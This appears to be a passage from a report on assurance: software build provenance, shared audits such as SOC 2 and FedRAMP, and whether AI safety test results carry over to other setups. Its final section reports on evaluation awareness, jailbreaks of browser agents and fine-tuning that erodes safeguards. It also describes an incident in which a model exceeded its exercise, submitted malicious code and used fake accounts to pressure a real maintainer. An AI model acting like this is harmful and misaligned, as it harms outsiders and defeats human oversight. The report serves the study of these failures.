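The objection is fair if the forms contained little that agencies could act on. But a signed statement has some value even when nobody checks it, because the signer is answerable if it turns out to be false. The form included a warning that a wilfully false statement could be a crime. That might have deterred an executive from lying, but it would have done much less to prevent honest mistakes about what the company's programmers did.

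### How build provenance works

Programmers write source code, which people can review. A build system then turns it into the package that users install. An attacker who controls the build system can add malicious code to the package, and reviewers of the source will see nothing wrong. This happened to SolarWinds, an American software company whose build system inserted the attacker's code each time it built the product.

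Provenance is meant to connect the package to its source. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for doing this. The specification compares an SBOM to the ingredient label on food, and SLSA to the factory hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label credible. SLSA's *Build* track defines four levels.

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
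| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record exists of how someone built the package | Catches mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Prevents tampering during the build |

Levels 2 and 3 differ mostly in whom a user has to trust. At Level 2, the platform signs the record, but the project's developers control what happens inside the build, so anyone who can interfere with the build can compromise the package. At Level 3, the platform has to prevent one build from affecting another, even within the same project. Users then depend on the platform's operator, and far fewer organisations run build platforms than write packages.

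A level doesn't cover whether the programmers wrote good code or whether the company meant the software to be malicious. It also applies only to one package, not to the packages inside it, so a product built at Level 3 can contain components with no provenance.

The level also depends on how much the build platform is trusted. According to SLSA's *Verifying artifacts*, whoever sets up the checking software decides which build platforms to recognise and the highest level to trust each one for. Two organisations could therefore check the same signed record and reach different levels because one trusts the platform more.

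### One verifier's verdict

Large programs can contain thousands of packages, and few users could check the provenance of every one. SLSA's *Verification summary* describes how a verifier that users trust can do this for them. The verifier checks a package and its attestations against a policy, then signs a short statement that the package passed or failed. Users can check that signature without seeing the underlying records, so the supplier can keep details of its build system confidential.

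The format avoids several of the mistakes in the hospital's purchasing file. A summary lists the verifier, the policy and the time of the check. It also includes a fingerprint of the exact file checked, so a vendor couldn't use a summary for version 4.1 to vouch for version 4.3. Users must accept a verifier's summaries only from the signers entitled to issue them.

But a summary replaces everyone's own check with one verdict, and relying parties may have no way to examine the reasons for it. The verifier can list the attestations it used but doesn't have to, and there is no standard field for an expiry date. It is also easy to confuse an empty entry for the levels of a package's dependencies, which means that the package has none, with a missing entry, which means that the verifier makes no claim about them. A purchasing system that treated the two alike would record a package whose dependencies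 nobody had checked as having no dependencies.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of free packages that programmers use to build web applications. One of them has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). On 11 May 2026, an attacker took about six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. The malicious code stole passwords and other credentials from the computers that installed it, then used them to infect other publishers' packages. By the end of the day it had reached at least 170 packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral AI.

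All 84 versions carried valid provenance, and the attacker hadn't forged any signatures. Malicious code had got into storage that the project's builds shared, and TanStack's genuine release process loaded it from there. The code then took over the temporary credential that identified the process to npm and published the packages under TanStack's name. The security firm Rapid7 (2026) noted that the attacker had not altered the release instructions.

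The signed records correctly identified TanStack's repository, its usual release process and its main branch, so a careful user who checked all three would have found nothing wrong with them. A verifier that checked only provenance could have issued a favourable summary for the malicious packages, giving even careful users less reason to look further.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* reports that outsiders noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. Snyk says that automated tools had flagged all the packages within six minutes of publication by looking for suspicious features in the code. Snyk is a security company with an interest in the success of such tools, but the point seems right, because checking the packages themselves could reveal problems that checking their origin could not. TanStack's own alerts missed the attack,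 and the project acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malicious code had not accidentally broken some of TanStack's tests.

The attack was discovered quickly, but it still hit companies that day, including Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* says that outside investigators later found no evidence of tampering with the production code the company delivers to users. The group that claimed the TanStack attack had also compromised Trivy, one of the SBOM generators compared above, in March. The tool that produces a company's component list can therefore be a security risk itself.

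### How Level 2 became Level 3

Reports of the attack soon included a mistake about the provenance. On the same day, Kurmi (2026) wrote in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, for the security firm StepSecurity, that the packages carried valid Level 3 attestations. Snyk and others repeated the claim. But Kurmi also reproduced one of the signed records, and it listed the builder, the repository and the release process but no level.

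The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 forbids a build from planting false entries in storage that another build uses or from accessing the platform's signing secrets. Both had happened at TanStack. According to the project, a platform that met Level 3 would have blocked this route of attack.

In the retelling, the packages' provenance was described as one level higher, although nobody had shown that the build platform met that level. This looks like laundering, but unusually, it damaged the standard's reputation. Readers could easily conclude that the highest level had failed and that moving up from Level 2 was a waste of effort, when the missing isolation had let the attacker in. Both firms did correctly explain that provenance doesn't show whether code is safe.

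The SLSA project has an interest in defending its own standard, but it appears to be right about the level, and anyone can check by comparing the published requirements with what happened. Its claim about prevention is weaker than it sounds, because Level 3 rules out this kind of interference by definition. A platform that allowed it would not have been at Level 3, whatever its operator believed. Users need to know whether a particular platform really isolates its builds, and for that they rely on somebody's assessment, which may be wrong. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by using a shared build process instead of writing their own. Fewer people can then interfere, but whoever controls the shared process becomes a more attractive target.

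### What would have caught it

The SLSA project defended provenance against critics who thought the attack had discredited it. Provenance records what happened, the project said, and each user needs a policy for deciding whether that is acceptable. A policy might, for example, reject any package from an unfamiliar builder. This is a good defence of provenance in general, and Level 2 records do stop an impostor from passing off a package as the product of somebody else's repository. But the defence doesn't help much with TanStack, because the build came from the expected builder. The project admits that no policy applied to the resulting attestation could have made up for a hijacked build.

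Snyk's advice to allow publication only from a named release process on a named branch has a similar weakness. The malicious packages came from the right process on the right branch, so this restriction alone would not have stopped them.

Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification added records about source code, such as who made a change and whether the required reviewers approved it. These records make it harder to slip malicious code into a project's source. They would probably not have exposed the TanStack attack, because the malicious code reached the release process through shared storage and was never part of the reviewed source.

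Monitoring would have worked better. Both build runs that published malicious packages failed because of the broken tests, and a failed run should not publish anything. The project says an alert for failed runs that publish packages could have exposed the problem within minutes. The usual provenance tools don't check whether a run succeeded, though adding this would take little work. A more careful attacker would make sure the tests passed, so the check would catch attackers' mistakes but isn't a general defence.

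Independent rebuilding goes further than examining a build record because it repeats the build. Another organisation builds the package from the same source code on its own systems and publishes the result. Users who install the rebuilt version avoid any problems introduced by the original build system. If the build is also reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file, anyone can check whether the two packages match. The malicious TanStack packages would not have matched a clean rebuild.

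Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting into any one build system in a year. If users install a package only when two independent builds match, the attacker has to get into both, and the chance falls to 0.01%. Unlike extra certificate authorities, extra rebuilders make users safer, as long as users require a match and the rebuilders don't share systems. The extra builds cost money, and many packages aren't reproducible yet. Rebuilding also doesn't catch malicious code in the source, because every rebuilder will produce the same malicious package.

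## What happens when audit reports are reused instead of repeated?

Repeating an audit of a whole company costs much more than having a computer rebuild a software package from its source code, because auditors have to interview staff, read documents and sample records. One auditor's report may therefore support hundreds of purchases. Two cases that became public in 2026, involving a Microsoft cloud service and a start-up called Delve, concern what buyers can learn from such a report.

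### Three documents that buyers ask for

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls a company uses to protect data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards, and its *System and Organization Controls* presents such reports as a way for customers to judge the risks of outsourcing. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *The Risks of Quick-Turn SOC Engagements and What CPAs Should Know* (2026), a SOC 2 examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

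But that assurance is limited. The AICPA's criteria are broad, and each company chooses its own controls to meet them and writes the description of its own system. The accountant tests the listed controls and gives an opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a past period, often between three months and a year.

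ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To get a certificate, a company needs policies, named people in charge, and procedures for assessing risks and correcting problems. The certification body audits this management system and not the behaviour of any model. (AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents, also calls for tests of the agent.)

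FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews cloud services for the US government. Before it existed, each agency vetted cloud services separately. FedRAMP's principle was "do once, use many times", so an agency could skip a security review that somebody else had already done to the same standard.

If the vendor of the ward assistant from the earlier example had all three documents, the hospital could learn something from each.

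| Document | What it covers | What the hospital might learn |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | The company's controls over a past period | The vendor's staff needed permission to open patient records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages its AI work | The vendor has a procedure for assessing the risk of wrong doses |
| FedRAMP authorisation | A cloud service's security, against federal standards | The service that stores the records has met federal security requirements |

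The hospital would still not know whether the assistant recommends dangerous doses.

### Five years of review for GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's Office services for sensitive government data. In 2026 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published an investigation of GCC High's FedRAMP review. The reporters used internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

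The Justice Department reviewed Microsoft's GCC High itself and approved it in early 2020. The approval put the product on the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public list that government buyers consult, with the status "in process". FedRAMP started its own review that April. Other agencies could install the product in the meantime, and the listing gave Microsoft free advertising.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which trace data from server to server and mark where it is encrypted. Microsoft said this was too difficult for the whole product, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy without specifying where on the route encryption happens. By October 2023 the reviewers had spent 480 hours on the product and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but still didn't have the diagrams. FedRAMP's interim director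 ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

Microsoft hired two outside assessors, first Coalfire and then Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence because it knew they might not want to criticise a paying client in an official report. If the reviewer is right, agencies that relied on the official assessment were missing its most important caveat.

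Kratos stands by its assessment and "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It says that Microsoft supplied all the diagrams FedRAMP required, and that its own conversations with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan. Kratos disagreed with the plan but gave some of its assessors more training. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

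Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and that FedRAMP had no standard for how the diagrams should look. The second point has some merit, although FedRAMP did give Microsoft a template. In 2024, a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. That team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services, email and Teams, and found fundamental problems, including with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says it never received this feedback. Still, the second team reached the same conclusion as the first without using the diagrams, so the dispute over them can't explain that conclusion.

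FedRAMP authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024. In its summary, the team explained that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP attached conditions and a cover report that described the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

The reviewers had concluded only that they could not tell whether GCC High was secure, and ProPublica does not report a break-in through any of the gaps they identified. But one of the unknowns came to light in 2025, when Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's earlier reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to service the department's cloud systems. The department required US citizens for such work unless it granted a waiver. Microsoft acknowledges that its written security plan didn't mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. The company has since ended the practice.

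### Whose review was it?

In December 2023, FedRAMP, Microsoft and the Justice Department met to discuss the stalled application. John Bergin, representing Microsoft, pointed out that the department and the assessor, Kratos, had already reviewed the product, and said FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" their findings. Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department's chief information officer, supported him. Bergin later told ProPublica that FedRAMP should have taken up any complaint with Kratos, since FedRAMP decides which firms may act as assessors.

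Bergin's argument was reasonable, since a shared review saves no work if every recipient repeats it, but it assumes that somebody in the chain did a complete review. FedRAMP doubted that the assessor had, and Microsoft had left the foreign engineers out of the security plan it gave the Justice Department. Other agencies took the department's approval as a sign that GCC High met federal standards. Defence contractors, including Boeing, bought it after Microsoft marketed it as meeting FedRAMP's requirements. FedRAMP then counted the agencies' use of GCC High as a reason to authorise it.

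Rogers stands by her department's evaluation and says FedRAMP was wrong to dismiss it. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and the GCC High decisions.

The hospitals in the earlier cascade ignored their own evidence and copied each other's purchases. FedRAMP's reviewers still looked at the evidence, but agencies' purchases made it more expensive to act on. Suppose, using invented figures, that a serious flaw in a product would cost each agency $100 million, and using the next-best product would cost it $1 million in lost convenience. Refusing the product is then worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above 1%. Once an agency has moved its email and files to the product, leaving costs another $9 million, so refusal is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%. A conscientious assessor that thinks there is a 5% chance of a flaw should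 therefore refuse the product before agencies adopt it but approve it afterwards, even though it has learned nothing reassuring about the product.

Approval may well be the right decision for agencies that have already moved, and FedRAMP's team called it the "better value". But an agency that has not moved sees the same authorisation and has no moving costs, so at 5% it should still choose another product. Letting existing customers stay but admitting no new ones would have suited both groups. Browser makers did roughly this with Entrust when they kept accepting its old certificates and rejected new ones.

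When a company can sell its product during a review, the reviewer's position also weakens every year that the review continues. FedRAMP could have refused authorization far more easily in 2020, when few agencies had anything to lose. Microsoft didn't necessarily stall on purpose. A Justice official told ProPublica that Bergin had complained about the delay because it limited Microsoft's ability to sell the product.

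The government has also changed its account of what FedRAMP is for. In a summer 2024 memorandum, the White House said the programme must be able to "analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud companies. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, has since told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". On this view, FedRAMP makes sure that agencies have the information to decide for themselves.

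The newer position has some merit, because an agency knows what data it will store and how much a leak would matter. But agencies often don't have the staff for a thorough review, which is much of the reason they share reviews. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. If neither the agencies nor FedRAMP can do the checking, they have to rely on the cloud companies' claims and the work of assessors paid by those companies. Insurance regulators left a similar gap when they accepted rating agencies because the SEC had registered them.

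### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that investors had valued it at $300 million. In March 2026, an anonymous group from companies that had been Delve's customers published *Delve* under the pen name DeepDelver (2026). The group accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions itself and passing them to audit firms that signed without real checks. Delve denies the accusations, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them.

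DeepDelver's main evidence came from a Delve spreadsheet that anyone with the link could open, which led to hundreds of draft reports. The group counted 494 SOC 2 drafts and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them and the same ungrammatical sentence about security policies in 492. Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests and verdict, although the customer had not yet filled in its own description.

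Of the 494 drafts, 259 were for Type II reports, which should record how the auditor tested each control at that company. All 259 stated that four controls could not be tested because no triggering event, such as a security incident or a significant change in key staff, had occurred. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in every draft.

If 99% of companies get through a three-month audit period without a security incident, all 259 would do so about 7% of the time, which is unlikely but possible. But even if 90% of companies had no significant staff changes in three months, the chance that all 259 had none would be about one in 700 billion (assuming that changes at one company don't affect another), so somebody almost certainly wrote that sentence once and copied it.

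Copying a sentence into a draft doesn't prove fraud. According to TechInformed, Delve replied on 20 March that it does not conduct audits, that only independent licensed auditors issue final reports and opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. Standard wording could innocently explain the similar descriptions, and an auditor could have replaced the draft conclusions after doing the tests. Putting a test result in a template before anyone has done the test is odd, but we can't tell from the drafts what the auditors did next. DeepDelver alleges that firms signed the template unchanged. Comparing the signed reports with the auditors' working papers would settle most of the dispute.

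Delve's chief executive had already told customers in December 2025 that the claims were false and their reports valid, while admitting that a staff error had exposed the drafts. Four days after its March statement, the company offered customers free repeat audits and security tests. In an April video, its founders accused "a malicious actor" of buying the service under false pretences and taking internal data, according to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software. That accusation, if true, would reflect on the conduct of Delve's accusers but wouldn't change what the drafts contain.

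DeepDelver also admits wrongdoing at one member's own company. Staff adopted Delve's ready-made policies although they knew these were inaccurate. When potential buyers sent security questionnaires, Delve's software used the policies to answer them, and claimed among other things that the company had undergone a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. No such test had taken place, but the company said nothing because it wanted the sales.

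On this account, a sentence in a template became company policy and then an answer to a customer, though nobody had done anything to make it true. Quite a few buyers never looked at the SOC 2 report. Others asked to see the penetration test, and the company lost several deals.

Hundreds of companies used Delve. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that some of them process Americans' health data. If their reports are false, those companies might wrongly believe that they comply with federal privacy law. They could also be liable to their own customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) raised this risk soon after the accusations appeared.

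### LiteLLM's certificates and its malware

LiteLLM, a Delve customer, makes a free tool that lets programmers use more than 100 language models through a single interface. The company advertised a SOC 2 Type II report on its website, along with a certificate for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. On 24 March 2026, days after the accusations against Delve, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The malicious versions stayed up for about 40 minutes.

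Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, traced the attack to Trivy, the security scanner that attackers had compromised that month. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without requiring a particular version that somebody had checked, and every step of the build could read the passwords for publishing new releases. The compromised scanner apparently took the passwords, and the attackers used them to publish releases.

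The attack on LiteLLM does not show that its certificates were worthless, nor does it prove the case against Delve. A SOC 2 auditor who asked whether LiteLLM scanned its code would have found that it did, and the attackers got in through that scan. No audit of an earlier period could have revealed that somebody would tamper with Trivy in March. A thorough auditor might have objected to the exposed passwords, and fixing them would have made the attack harder, but a certificate would not have prevented the attack by itself, whoever prepared it.

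Later events support this. Six days after the attack, Dholakia (2026) announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would redo its certification with Vanta, another compliance company, and look for independent auditors. The new SOC 2 Type II report was ready on 8 September, and LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* described it as "validated by an independent auditor". On 21 October, attackers got malware into another release.

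*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced this second attack to a master key that the company accidentally published in May. Staff noticed at the time and deleted the file, but nobody revoked the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The key had therefore been usable for about four months when the new SOC 2 report came out. Users downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times, according to the security firm Wiz.

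After the first attack, LiteLLM planned to sign its releases so that users could confirm where they came from. But LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that in October its own system built, signed and published the malicious version, so the signature was genuine, as it was with TanStack.

Contractors for Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, filed at least four class actions in April over a data breach in March, HR Dive reported. One complaint also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve as defendants. A court that hears that case may have to consider how much assurance a SOC 2 report gives people who never saw it.

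### What a careful buyer could have found

An agency considering GCC High in 2025 could have learned about its problems from the cover report in FedRAMP's file. A defence contractor who saw only that the product was authorised had no such warning, and the assessors' reported doubts never appeared in the official assessment. The reviewers had done useful work, but most parties relying on it received only the verdict. Putting the main reservations next to the word "authorised" on the Marketplace would have taken almost no effort.

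If the accusations against Delve are true, the same remedy would not have helped its customers' customers, because there were no reservations to pass on. A buyer could have read a whole report and found little wrong apart from some clumsy English. The copying became obvious only when somebody compared hundreds of reports, and companies normally keep their SOC 2 reports confidential. Web certificates are public, so Google could find Symantec's improper ones in a few minutes. A buyer with only one SOC 2 report cannot make that kind of comparison and would have to ask for the underlying records, such as the penetration test.

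The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, is better placed to make the comparison. In February, before the accusations, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned about reports that accountants signed within days or weeks. The AICPA has since said it is "looking into" anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It can discipline its members and refer unlicensed firms to state regulators, but it has not announced any findings.

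In May 2026 the AICPA also changed its guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer who sees warning signs may now compare several of a firm's SOC 2 files, often about five. If the risk assessments and tests are identical, the reviewer may conclude that the firm broke professional standards.

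A reviewer who reads only one of a firm's reports can't find a match, but reading five is enough to expose a firm that copies everything. If the firm copies half its reports, a random sample of five has an 81% chance of including at least two copies, which the reviewer can match. If it copies one in ten, the chance falls to 8%, although comparing the sample with the previous year's reports may reveal more matches.

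## When does a safety result for one AI system stop applying to another?

A company's data protection practices usually change slowly, so an honest SOC 2 report can stay roughly accurate for months. AI systems change much faster. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and two successors by November. A buyer can easily have an accurate report on a model that has since been superseded.

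### What a result depends on

Testers examine a model in one setup, and many parts of that setup can change the result. These include the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers produced by training, and the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions and comes before anything a user types. Safeguards matter too, such as separate programs that block or redirect some requests, as do tools that let the model do things like run code or open web pages. The result also depends on how many attempts the testers give the model and how skilled they are at drawing out what it can do.

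Two products with identical weights can behave differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards passed questions on some topics to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and went to a small group of approved organisations. A tester who asked Fable 5 about cyberattacks might therefore have graded Opus 4.8's answers and learned little about Mythos 5. The current versions also share one model and differ in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

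*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes Meta's report on its model Muse Spark. Meta found that the model probably posed a high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, but an acceptable risk with safeguards inside the Meta AI product. Anyone who cited the second finding for a copy without those safeguards would be vouching for a setup that Meta thought was probably high-risk.

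The number of attempts matters because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one question once in 200 attempts. A tester who asks once will almost certainly record a safe answer, but someone who asks 500 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

OpenAI warned in its system card for o1, an older reasoning model, that its test results were a lower bound on the risk, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more. It had also tested a near-final version and said that the released version might perform differently. Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability therefore applies to new setups more reliably than evidence that it lacks one. If testers get a model to design a working cyberattack, it will probably still have that ability in a new setup. If they fail, the model may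 lack the ability, or they may not have tried hard enough.

### Fine-tuning, updates and added tools

Many companies adapt a model to their own work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. They also fine-tuned another model, Llama 2, on a standard set of harmless instructions. Its rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, which suggests that a company could weaken a model's safety training by accident.

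The damage can also appear in unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, such as praise for AI rule over humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. A company that retested only the model's coding after the first fine-tuning would have missed the misalignment.

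These models are old, but fine-tuning remains a problem for safeguards. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on open protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. AISI found the filtering effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

Developers' own updates can improve one safety result and worsen another. UK AISI tested whether models would undermine AI safety research and found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 started any sabotage unprompted. Both also refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier models did. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way at about twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6.

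Giving a model a browser can change its safety result even if its weights stay the same. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 100 harmful tasks that involve a web browser. Models that refused such requests in a chat window often attempted them when they could operate the browser. After people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. Refusal training had mostly taught the models what to write in a conversation, and it carried over poorly to actions in a browser.

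### When a model notices the test

Retesting the exact product solves many of these problems, but a model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The LessWrong review *where we are on evaluation awareness* collects several measurements. Outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, mentioned that it might be in a test in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. On one set of artificial scenarios, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during the later stages of its training, and Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios closely resembled some used in that training. The evaluation group Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

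Such counts miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic has looked for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. For Mythos Preview it found them in 7.6% of the turns in its audits, and in most cases the model had written nothing about a test. By November 2026 the company was publishing a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if test awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports scores on this measure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint seems right, because a hospital told that 43% of transcripts were affected can't tell whether to trust the result slightly less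 or to ignore it.

Researchers have tested the effect by editing a model's written reasoning. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the model misbehaved covertly more often when researchers removed its remarks about being tested, and less often when they inserted such remarks. This suggests tests make models look better behaved than they are.

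But another experiment in the LessWrong review had the opposite result. When researchers rewrote test prompts to look like ordinary requests, deceptive answers became about 25% less common on average. Adding a fixed margin to every score therefore can't correct for test awareness.

### The July 2026 attack, replayed

In July 2026, UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tested models under deliberately permissive conditions, with an open internet connection and some safety filters disabled. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and targeted a real programmer who maintained public software. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the programmer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed, but Anthropic's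 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts actions beyond the permitted scope in nine of the 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI. They restarted the task from a summary of Mythos 5's progress just before it submitted the malicious code. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing reached the real internet. They then inserted as many as 16 clarifications into the summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

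After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with its task instead, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Anyone who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have thought it safe. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm, although for three of them this difference between answers and actions mostly disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

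Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often they would attack an outsider in the same way.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
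| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's seems less likely to hold in other settings. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might go further where an attack is easier. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because its long reasoning used up its text limit before the exercise ended in 153 of 200 runs.

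The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. A loss of skill can't explain the fall, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 on its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5.1 might be better aligned, or it might have recognized that it was being tested. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the fall to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the fall came from training.

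A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may also behave worse than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. They were, and its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but it might behave better on a real network. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss such behaviour. During the original incident, Mythos 5 also wrote that its target was simulated, but the target was a real person.

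### Can tests of behaviour support what governments ask for?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that better testing won't solve this problem for some claims. They reviewed 21 laws, codes and policies from around the world and concluded that many now presume evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and can't help cause a catastrophe.

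This is the weakest premise. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the primary legal text, and they had to judge what each document implicitly assumes. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to prove that a hidden objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer can comply with a law while the underlying claim stays unverified. Readers may then take compliance as proof, which would launder the claim.

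Their next premise, that outside evaluators mostly see only what a model does, is largely correct. Groups such as AISI and Apollo mainly give models tasks and observe the results. They sometimes get deeper access, but only if the developer agrees.

A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested will produce the same test record as a model that never had one, so testers can't use the record to tell them apart. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If it would hide the objective perfectly, the chance is still 5% no matter how many tests it passes.

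Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioural tests are good evidence of bias, robustness and the presence of an ability, but can't rule out deception or hidden objectives. Even a true claim has what they call "fragile assurance" if independent parties can't check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support it.

The best reply is that the logical point assumes a model can hide its objective perfectly. If a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in one test out of five, and the tests are independent, ten passes lower the chance that it has one from 5% to about 0.6%. Testers can also make hiding harder. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios in which a model works as a coding assistant inside an AI company, and the models couldn't reliably tell these from real use. A model that can't recognise a test can't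 choose to behave well only during tests. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they examined.

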